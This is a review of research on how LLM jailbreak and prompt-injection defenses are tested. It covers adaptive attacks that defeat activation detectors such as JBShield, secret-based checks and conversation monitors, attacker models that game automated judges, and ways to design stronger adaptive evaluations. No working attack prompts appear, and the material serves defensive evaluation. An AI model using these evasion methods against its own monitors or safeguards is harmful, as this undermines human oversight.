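In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six wrappers that act on the prompt or the conversation, including SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and a perplexity filter. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They describe their attacker as non-adaptive because nobody tuned the prompts to any wrapper. The prompts are therefore a new fixed suite, although they are the kind of attack that these wrappers were not built to stop.

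Without a defense, four of the six open-weight models refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, for an average compliance rate of 13.3%. The average was 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 11.5% with the perplexity filter, so none of the three defenses was a clear improvement.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that wrappers can make a model less safe. Their main example is SmoothLLM: Phi-4's rate rose from 24% without it to 38% with it. But Phi-4's rate also changed with the perplexity filter, falling to 11%, 13 points below the baseline, even though the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 records and so cannot have blocked any attacks. Chance variation in the model's answers, or some difference in how the team ran the two conditions, must account for that drop, and could also account for much of the 14-point rise with SmoothLLM.

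Self-denoised smoothing, which hides random words and has the model fill them in again, produced a larger change that is harder to dismiss. It halved Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, but Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36%, so a developer couldn't count on the defense to work on a new model.

The audit's multi-turn test produced the worst results. When the attacker spread a request over four turns, 42% of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. These included conversations with every model that had refused all the single prompts. A monitor that watched the whole conversation raised no alarm in 87.9% of those jailbreaks. The monitor's low alarm rate is the better evidence of how much it helped, since the audit compares the 42% with a baseline of single prompts, which is the wrong comparison for that purpose.

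### Detectors that read activations

JBShield checks the vectors inside a model instead of the text. It measures one signal for harmful content and another for jailbreaking, and blocks a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its inventors reported an attack success rate of 0%, including against an attack they had modified to evade the detector. Researchers who test their own defense adaptively can still report a score that doesn't last. According to Derya and Sunar, the inventors gave few details of the modified attack and had not released its code.

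Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full access to Llama 3 8B and to JBShield's settings. Their first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly all attempts, leaving a success rate of 6%. Their final attack also pushed the signal for harmful content below its threshold. The jailbreak signal stayed high throughout, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals exceed their thresholds.

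The published success rates count only the goals for which the attack produced a finished string. The final attack finished 88 strings for 100 goals, and 53.4% of them worked, for 47 successes. An intermediate attack, aimed at the detector alone, finished 94 strings, and 50.0% of them worked, also for 47 successes. The two attacks are therefore tied per goal, although Derya and Sunar conclude that the best results come from attacking the model's refusals and the detector together.

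JBShield also has a mitigation step, which changes the model's activations when it detects one of the signals. With this step on, the attack succeeded with 30.7% of the strings and on 27 of the 100 goals. The full defense therefore stopped about 20 jailbreaks that got past the detector. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts and attacked it again each time. The attack still worked after every recalibration, with success rates between 44% and 64% without mitigation and between 26% and 38% with it.

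### Defenses that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden check to detect injected instructions. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and flags the incoming text as dangerous if the model fails. Its original evaluation reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that passed the check and still made the target model do a different task from the one its user had set. The target model did that task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defense.

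MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this procedure. When Nasr and colleagues described the procedure to the attacker, the success rate rose to 95%. MELON is one of the few defenses tested against the same attack with and without knowledge of the defense. Searching against the defended system accounted for most of the attack's success, and the knowledge added 19 points.

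### People against the search algorithm

The human competition and the search attack shared 29 AgentDojo scenarios, which combined several defenses with several models. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69%, with 800 queries per scenario.

The group of people outperformed the search attack, but the two figures come from very different amounts of effort. Up to about 500 people could try each scenario, and a single success counted for the whole group, while the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

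The organizers didn't tell participants that a defense might be present, so participants broke these systems without studying the defense. They repeatedly tried attacks and watched how the agent responded. This evidence covers only prompt injection, and it applies more to persistent attackers with useful feedback than to experts with inside knowledge.

The success rate per submission is a much less reliable guide than whether anyone succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defense. PromptGuard can only block text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the two groups of submissions probably came from people with different skill or practice. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON. This may be a real effect, but it's hard to be sure because the attackers may have differed here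 too.

### Attacks that fool the judge

An attack that searches for a high score may find a flaw in the scoring rather than in the defense. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, counting an attack as successful if the model printed a certain phrase. Their attacker model learned to repeat the phrase many times in the text it wrote. This earned a high score by making the target model more likely to print the phrase, but it only exploited language models' general tendency to repeat text they are given.

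For RPO and circuit breakers, the attacker's score included the output of HarmBench's classifier, so training could have led the attacker toward answers that the classifier wrongly flags as harmful. The team checked all successful attacks by hand to rule this out. Without that check, the 98% and 100% results would be much less believable. AgentDojo's automatic check also made mistakes sometimes in the human competition, and human judges ruled on appeals.

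A judge's mistake can also hide a successful attack. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the attack made the target model include text in its answer that misled the output filter. The same text might have led the judge to rate a harmful answer as harmless, so the team removed it before judging. They also counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score. Both steps make the 71% more credible, though it still depends on an automated judge.

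Le and colleagues traced AutoDAN-Turbo attempt by attempt on 100 goals. The attack stopped as soon as a judge gave an answer the top score, so one mistaken top score was enough to record a jailbreak. This probably inflates the success rates with and without Llama Guard 3 by similar amounts, so the finding that the guard made almost no difference is more reliable than the 98% success rate.

### Defenses that held up, at least so far

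Two defenses in the table kept attack success below 20%. In both cases the only test comes from the people who proposed the defense.

Derya and Sunar designed RTV after breaking JBShield. RTV compares a prompt's activations at three layers and five token positions with those of ordinary prompts, and flags anything unusual. It caught all 164 attack strings that they had made for JBShield. They then wrote two attacks for RTV, again with full access, and tried each on 100 goals. The better one succeeded on 7% of them and used about 13 times as many optimization steps as the attack on JBShield.

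This is a more serious self-test than most papers include, but there are three reasons to doubt the 7%. Both attacks were variants of GCG, on a single model. Published attacks of other kinds may also do better, since RTV flagged only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN. (Those figures count detections, and some of the undetected prompts may not have produced harmful answers.)

The last reason is a possible mistake in the attack's formula. Derya and Sunar say that one part of it moves the prompt's activations toward those of harmless prompts, but as printed, it rewards moving them farther away. The researchers tried five weights for this part and got the best results with the smallest, as we would expect if this part was hindering the attack. This may only be a misprint, but if the code contains the same mistake, a corrected attack could succeed much more often.

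When a judge finds that an attack has succeeded, SED, the defense proposed by Le and colleagues, writes a rule about what went wrong and adds the relevant rules to later prompts. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 18% and X-Teaming's from 50% to 8%. In the trace of 100 goals, the ten jailbreaks that succeeded against SED took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with three on the undefended model.

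SED starts each test with no rules and then faces the same attack on one goal after another, so its score partly measures how quickly it learns that attack. In a test with X-Teaming and GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues froze the rules after 100 goals to see how much continued learning matters. The attack succeeded on 23.4% of goals without a defense, 13.4% with frozen rules and 9.4% with continued learning. SED had still learned the frozen rules from the same attack, so this doesn't show how it would do against a new one.

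Nobody has yet attacked SED's memory. Le and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false experiences in systems that learn this way, so a test designed for SED would have to include that attack. The rules also made the model slightly less useful, lowering its score on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, from 67.3% to 63.1%.

Nasr and colleagues left one group of prompt injection defenses out of their study because their search attack would have been certain to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, such as CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot change which actions it takes. The finding that none of the 12 defenses was robust therefore doesn't extend to these designs. They suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which makes the agent noticeably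 less useful. They also offer little help against jailbreaks, because the untrusted text is then the user's own request, which the model has to read before it can plan.

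## Why fixed-suite scores overstate robustness

A defense can stop a fixed suite of attacks and still fail against a determined attacker for several reasons, which most published comparisons don't separate. When they move from the fixed suite to the determined attacker, they usually change the attacks, the budget and the attacker's access all at once. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, changes fewer of these at a time.

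### The same battles after one round and after 15

The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a routine job, such as answering support tickets or reviewing code, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. The attacker wins if a program detects that the output breaks a specific rule, for example by including a forbidden code. The scenarios mostly test prompt injection and secret leaks, so they provide evidence about attackers who can react but not about any jailbreak defense.

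An attacking model has up to 15 rounds. Before each new attempt, it sees the defending model's earlier replies and whether each attempt worked. The defending model starts every round afresh, with no memory of the others. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles. Jain, Hartmann and Li then scored the saved battles as if they had ended earlier, so the scenarios, attackers and defenders are the same in every row of this table:

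| Rounds counted | Attacks that beat Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The ICML abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

The first-round inputs resemble a fixed suite in that the attacker wrote them before seeing this defender respond. Later rounds add both extra tries and feedback. To separate the two, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave some attackers 15 attempts without access to their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36, so nearly all of the gain came from reacting to the defender. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so feedback seems to help only attackers that can use it well.

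The study's design partly explains the size of the jump. The team revised scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, and the history test used three scenarios in which attacks had already worked. The defender also started each round with no memory of earlier ones, which favours the attacker. In a separate test with Opus attacking, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender remembered the earlier rounds. But chatbot users can usually open a new conversation, so a defender without that memory is realistic for many products.

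### Fifty approaches that each work 5% of the time

The attacker's freedom to choose matters even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose that there are 50 ways to attack a system, that each succeeds on 5% of harmful goals, and that their successes are independent. A suite containing all 50 has an average attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who may try all of them on one goal fails only if every one fails:

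P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 92%

Fourteen approaches are enough to give an attacker a better than even chance of success. The 5% mean success rate and the 92% chance that at least one attack succeeds are both accurate.

Real approaches are not independent, because some goals are easier than others for all of them. To allow for this, give each goal its own success probability p, which averages 5% over all goals and follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The attacker's chance on a randomly chosen goal is then 1 minus the average of (1 − p)⁵⁰, which depends on the correlation between two approaches' results on the same goal:

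| Correlation between approaches | Success with one approach | Success with all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

With a correlation of 1, all 50 approaches work on the same 5% of goals, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more than one. But if the correlation is 0.3, an attacker who tries all 50 succeeds at more than six times the suite's average rate.

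Successes can also be concentrated in a few approaches. If two of the 50 always work, a third works half the time and the other 47 never do, the average is still 5%, but anyone who finds one of the first two succeeds on every goal. A suite of five randomly chosen approaches would have a 72% chance of missing all three, in which case the evaluator would report an attack success rate of 0%. Llama 2's results in JailbreakBench looked much like this.

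Jain, Hartmann and Li offer some evidence on how much real attackers overlap. They report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, with three times the budget. That says little about correlation, because two models almost never write exactly the same text, and the pooled totals are simply the three separate counts added up. It is more informative to count the scenarios in which each attacker won at least once:

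| Defender | Scenarios the best attacker broke | Scenarios all three broke together | Expected if attackers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7 of 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 21 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 21 | 12 | 14 |

The attackers overlap more than independent attackers would, though the counts are small. Adding attackers helped most against Gemini and not at all against Opus.

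### Causes in the defense and in the test

The 50-approach model assumes that the suite is a fair sample of what attackers can do. Often it isn't, for reasons that an evaluator can investigate separately:

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The developers tuned the defense with the suite in view | New attacks from the same families, with the same budget, succeed more often than the listed ones |
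| The defense detects or destroys a surface feature that the listed attacks share | An attack works again after a change to that feature alone |
| The defense hampers the attack's search | A working input turns up by another route, such as a different algorithm or a person |
| The stored prompts fit another system | They also fail after a harmless change to the system that has no defensive purpose |
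| The budget was too small | Success is still rising when the budget runs out |

An honest developer can fit a defense to the suite without training on any of its prompts, simply by trying ten versions and keeping the one with the lowest attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues point out that public attack sets are very small, which makes overfitting likely. In most of machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful on cases similar to the ones it has seen, but an attacker looks for cases that are different.

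He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven prompt injection defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Taking the most successful attack on each defense, they found an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed templates and 41.8% for attacks that revised their text after watching the agent. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points instead of 20.1. The researchers attribute the gap to two causes: existing defenses check whether a text looks like a known injection, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, and developers train defenses on a handful of attack styles.

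Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The gap is probably also wider because He and colleagues ran the templates on 420 cases but the revising attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Running the templates on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

#### Blocking a surface feature

Perplexity filters are the clearest example of a defense that reacts to a surface feature. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, so every plain harmful request on that list passes. The filter still blocked at least 99% of the GCG prompts for five models. But it did not make the models any less likely to answer the prompts it let through,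 which is why such a filter did nothing against the AIM template on Vicuna.

The score of a narrow defense depends on how many of the listed attacks exploit the weakness it addresses. Jain, Hartmann and Li added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the two scenarios where the attacker invents an authority, they fell from 23 out of 90 to none, but in the scenario about leaking another user's password, they stayed at 18 out of 45. The same paragraph could therefore look like a perfect defense or a useless one, depending on which of these scenarios a suite included.

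#### Stored attacks on the wrong system

Jain, Hartmann and Li also tested whether saved attacks still work when replayed. They replayed the inputs from 62 battles the attacker had won, three times against each of the three defenders. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the defender the attacker had originally faced and 11.8% of the time against the other two. Most of the successful transfers were attacks found on GPT-5.4 that also worked on Gemini. The remaining pairings had a combined success rate of about 5%.

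The 67.2% success rate without a defense matters as much as the 11.8%. Every replayed attack had succeeded once before, but about a third of the replays failed on the same undefended model, presumably in large part because models don't answer the same way each time. An evaluator who assumed that stored attacks always work would credit a useless defense with stopping a third of them. This is another reason to replay the attacks on the undefended system too.

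Adding a wrapper to a model changes the target less than switching to another company's model, so transfer probably weakens stored prompts less in a typical defense test. An evaluator could measure this effect with a dummy wrapper that adds a harmless sentence to each prompt. If the stored prompts also fail against the dummy, the real defense deserves less credit for stopping them.

#### Budgets and flat curves

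Between rounds 10 and 15, the success rate was still rising against all three defenders, so 15 rounds were too few to show where it would level off. A success rate that stays flat as the attack's budget grows is harder to interpret, because the defense may have no weaknesses left that this attack can find, or the attack may have stopped improving while weaknesses remain. For example, the success rate of attackers without access to their history stayed at zero on scenarios where attackers with access kept winning.

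### The precedent in image classification

Researchers learned to recognize stuck attacks on image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often invisible to people, that make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers find these changes by computing gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to make a mistake more likely.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference that were presented as secure against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradients missing, random or too extreme for an attack to follow. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

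One of their techniques shows how such a defense can fail without having removed any adversarial examples. Suppose the defense cleans up a picture x with a preprocessing step g before the classifier f reads it. If g involves something like rounding, it has no useful gradient and the attack stalls. But g barely changes the picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

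The attacker runs the picture through the real defense, uses this approximation only to decide what to change next, and repeats. For randomized defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The earlier attacks could not find the pictures that fooled the classifier, even though those pictures already existed.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defense is only hampering the attack's search for adversarial examples. A gradient-free attack may do better than a gradient-based one, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses. The success rate may also fail to rise when the attacker can make larger changes. Another sign, an unrestricted attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time, doesn't carry over to text. An unrestricted attack on an image classifier should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole image.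 A language model can refuse any prompt, so an unrestricted jailbreak attack that sometimes fails isn't necessarily faulty.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defenses, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors, and circumvented every one. In most cases, their attacks reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline model.

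Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defenses. Many of the inventors had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defense. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't a failure rate for all published defenses, but it does show that an adaptive test run by a defense's own inventors can be too weak. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

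### Why images have a standard test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated test with no settings for the evaluator to tune. It combines two gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, a third that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models. In all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation found a lower accuracy under attack than the model's original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

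AutoAttack runs a fixed list of four attacks, but it computes new adversarial images for each model. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so the final score counts an image as a failure for the model if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The leaderboard depends on three conditions:

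- An agreed limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, one version of the test lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255. Changes this small shouldn't alter what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same and the evaluator only has to compare it with the classifier's.
- Restrictions on defenses. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, those that involve randomness, and those that run an optimization while classifying. These features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness.
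- A warning. If the random search lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2%, AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly unreliable.

This warning would have applied to a network that replaced a standard component with one whose output jumps abruptly. The network's reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running the random search 30 times instead of once lowered that to 7.4%. Even under these favourable conditions, the standard test overstated this network's robustness more than twofold. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from outsiders' adaptive attacks and displays the lowest known accuracy.

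The restrictions explain how AutoAttack could succeed in the same year that Tramèr and colleagues declared automation impossible. Defenses that need a tailored attack mostly don't qualify for the leaderboard. Many jailbreak defenses wouldn't qualify either. For example, SmoothLLM is random, and a guard model's yes-or-no verdict provides no gradient.

The other two conditions are also missing for text. There is no agreed limit on changes, and it's hard to think of a sensible one. Image attackers want their changes to go unnoticed, but as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues note, nobody checks prompts by eye, and the only real limit is the length of text a model can read. Allowing only small edits to the harmful request would exclude role-play, translation and most of the other jailbreaks people use. There is also no known correct answer to compare with, so the evaluator has to rely on a fallible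 judge.

Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images. Gradients are a much poorer guide because a token can only be replaced by a different token, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

### Arguments for fixed suites

Because text is so hard to search, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues hoped that defenses that failed for images might work for language models. They tested this by adding a term to GCG that rewards low perplexity, to help its prompts pass the filter. GCG could not both evade the filter and jailbreak the model. When its prompts passed the basic filter almost every time, they worked about as well as no attack, and only 20% of them passed the windowed version. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did somewhat better. Jain,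 Schwarzschild and colleagues left open whether stronger optimizers would appear.

Nasr and colleagues still find gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other kinds. But this weakness has protected models less than hoped, because attackers didn't need a better optimizer. Both people and language models, as in PAIR, can write prompts fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. People are a much greater threat to language models than they were to image classifiers, which nobody could fool reliably by adjusting pixels by hand. An optimizer's weakness protects a model only from attacks that use that optimizer. If the test suite uses the same optimizer, the defense looks stronger than it is.

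Another argument for fixed suites is that they test defenses against unskilled attackers. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably copy something they found online, and few will spend weeks studying a guard model. Nasr and colleagues, among the strongest critics of fixed suites, grant that detectors are useful because they can block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A company that wants fewer successful jailbreaks overall has good reason to install a detector.

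To represent unskilled attackers, a fixed suite has to resemble what they currently use, in roughly the same proportions. A list of academic attacks from 2023 doesn't. Even a suite that does will stop representing them once someone posts an attack designed for the product being tested. Unskilled attackers can simply copy that attack, and the replays by Jain, Hartmann and Li suggest that it would often work again on the same system.

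The number of attackers matters as well. Suppose a defense cuts the success rate of a casual attempt from 5% to 0.1%, and 1,000 people each try once. The expected number of successes falls from 50 to one, a great improvement if each success does only a little harm. But there is still a 63% chance that at least one person succeeds. If that person gets information they can pass on, such as instructions for a weapon, the improvement is worth much less.

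Defenders can also object that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues think robustness against attackers with full access is too high a bar in many situations. Somebody who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. They propose limiting the number of calls the attacker can make to the model, and argue that a defense which greatly raises the number of calls an attack needs is valuable even if it can still be broken.

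Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers plenty of computing power. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they distinguish such a defense from one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. The distinction is fair, though for many products, needing a day on a cluster would deter nearly all attackers.

Computing power doesn't explain the gap in general, although it is a stronger objection to results that needed model weights or hundreds of processor hours. In the benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, the attackers had no access to weights, and each battle took at most 15 calls to the defender and about as many to the attacking model. The attackers' success rate still rose from almost nothing to between 8% and 17%.

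The objection also doesn't support fixed suites in particular. If the cost of an attack is what matters, an evaluator should measure the cost of the cheapest successful attack, as FAR.AI's leaderboard tries to do.

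## Adding an adaptive test to a fixed-suite evaluation

An evaluator who has run a fixed suite already has most of what an adaptive test needs: the packaged system, the harmful goals, a judge and an undefended baseline. The evaluator still needs an attacker who tries to break this particular defense, and permission from whoever runs the system, since the provider can't tell the test from a real attack.

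### Designing the test

The evaluator should write down the claim and the threat model before any attacks begin. "The filter stops jailbreaks" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how many jailbreaks, by whom, or after how much effort. A testable claim is that attackers who can read replies but not weights, and can send up to 500 queries per goal, succeed on at most 10% of the goals.

The claim also determines what counts as a successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built around Claude. They were worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all queries in a field such as chemical weapons, because an amateur would need help with many separate steps. Their testers therefore had to get ten forbidden questions answered with one strategy. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed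 by this goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Publishing how many questions each attempt got answered, as Sharma and colleagues did, shows both universal and partial jailbreaks.

The test should cover the whole configured system, including its filters. In Sharma and colleagues' test, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Testing the filter alone would have missed this error.

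Testers should get a description of the defense and, where possible, its code. Real attackers may have neither, but a defense that fails once its design leaks is weaker than it looks. Automated search should send every trial prompt through the defended system and use its responses, including refusals.

One kind of search isn't enough for an adaptive test. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran two kinds against a guard model in front of Vicuna. The first recombined stock sentences, tried a median of 720 candidates per goal and succeeded 3% of the time. The second used an attacker model to rewrite the request, tried 24 candidates and succeeded 19% of the time.

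The evaluator also sets a query budget in advance and reports success as a curve, S(b), the share of goals on which the attack succeeds within b queries. The curve shows how quickly the defense fails and whether success was still rising when the budget ran out. A shorter test can miss successes that a longer one would find. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, anyone could attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

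Human attackers should test the defense as well as automated ones, and they need enough time and a reason to persist. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report and let participants resubmit once after telling them which answers had been detailed enough. For human attackers, the horizontal axis of the curve can show hours spent.

Finally, someone has to read the apparent successes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 test of two Anthropic models, the evaluators had every apparent success from hundreds of thousands of attempts judged again. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic responded that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an evaluator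 can check the logs to see which model produced an output.

Reading a sample of the failures is just as useful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author read 618 answers, most of them hard cases, and counted 494 as jailbreaks, while the automated judges counted 402. The main judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, 167 of which a second judge labeled harmful.

### Checking that the test works

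A low success rate can come from a strong defense or a broken attack. Three checks help to tell them apart:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The same attack, with the same budget, succeeds on the undefended model | The attack has a bug, or the model refuses these goals anyway. The test can't measure what the defense adds. |
| Success doesn't fall as the budget grows | The harness is discarding successful prompts, the search is following a misleading score, or there are too few runs. |
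| The adaptive attack succeeds at least as often as the replayed one | Adapting the attack has weakened it, or the search was too short. |

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Llama 2 show how a block rate can overstate protection without the first check. One of their defenses, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (a probe), blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 goals without the defense. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in their fixed test by dropping every prompt that failed on a model without safety training.

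For the second check, S(b) can't fall as b increases within a single run, because a goal still counts as broken after an attack has succeeded on it, so a drop means there is a counting error. Separate runs with different budgets can vary by chance, so a small dip between them is a reason to repeat the runs before looking for a bug.

The simplest way to pass the third check is to start the adaptive search from the stored prompts and keep them as candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a defense from the prompts produced by the undefended run. The defended system therefore faces a longer search than the undefended one. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 15% of goals without a defense and on 50% behind a wrapper similar to SmoothLLM, so the wrapper appeared to make the model much less safe.

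To test whether the wrapper had made the model more vulnerable, they sent the prompts from the longer search to both systems. The prompts succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended model and 53% behind the wrapper, a difference that could be chance. Most of the wrapper's apparent harm therefore came from better prompts. An evaluator should always try the new prompts on the undefended model too.

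### Comparing attacks under a shared fluency limit

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for text comparable to the agreed limit on how much an attack may change an image. The rule limits how improbable a prompt may be and counts the computation needed to find the prompt.

They first counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token w after token v is

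P(w | v) = count(v, w) ÷ count(v)

with a small correction so that unseen pairs don't have a probability of zero. For eight consecutive tokens, which form seven pairs, the perplexity is

PPL = (Π 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁))^(1/7), for i from 2 to 8

The filter allows a prompt if its perplexity stays below 38,276 at every position of a sliding window. This limit lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. The check requires only a table lookup and is the same for every target model. Boreiko and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations, which don't depend on the hardware.

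They ran five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 HarmBench goals, first without the limit and then in versions adapted to satisfy it. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, which builds a fluent suffix token by token | 10% | 10% |

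The limit stopped nearly all the unadapted prompts from random search and GCG. An evaluator who replayed only those prompts would have reported an almost perfect defense against an attack that succeeds 82% of the time once adapted.

The results also update the 2023 finding that GCG couldn't both pass a perplexity filter and jailbreak the model. On 50 goals against Llama 2, Boreiko and colleagues compared their limit with a windowed filter that uses the model's own probabilities:

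| Filter on Llama 2 | Success of random search | Median computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair limit | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ |

An evaluator who stopped the search at 10¹⁷ operations would probably have rated the last filter far above the other, although attacks eventually succeed at the same rate against both. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. The attacker does need more compute, but a factor of four or five is unlikely to deter many people.

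A tighter limit stops more attacks. When it let through only 95% of ordinary text, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2. Even the generous limit can disadvantage users of some languages. It rejected 69% of the HarmBench requests when they were translated into Finnish and 29% in German, but none in Korean or Chinese. The method is best suited to comparing automated attacks, because it doesn't account for the time people spend on an attack, and a role-play script in plain English passes easily.

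### Measuring whether another filter helps

A developer who adds a second filter hopes it will catch what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people use to judge this:

- Shared vulnerable goals: whether the same goals fall when an attacker works on each defense separately, with different prompts.
- Shared failures on a prompt: how often both defenses let the same prompt through.
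- The assembled system's success rate: how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers together.

If two defenses fail on a given prompt with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

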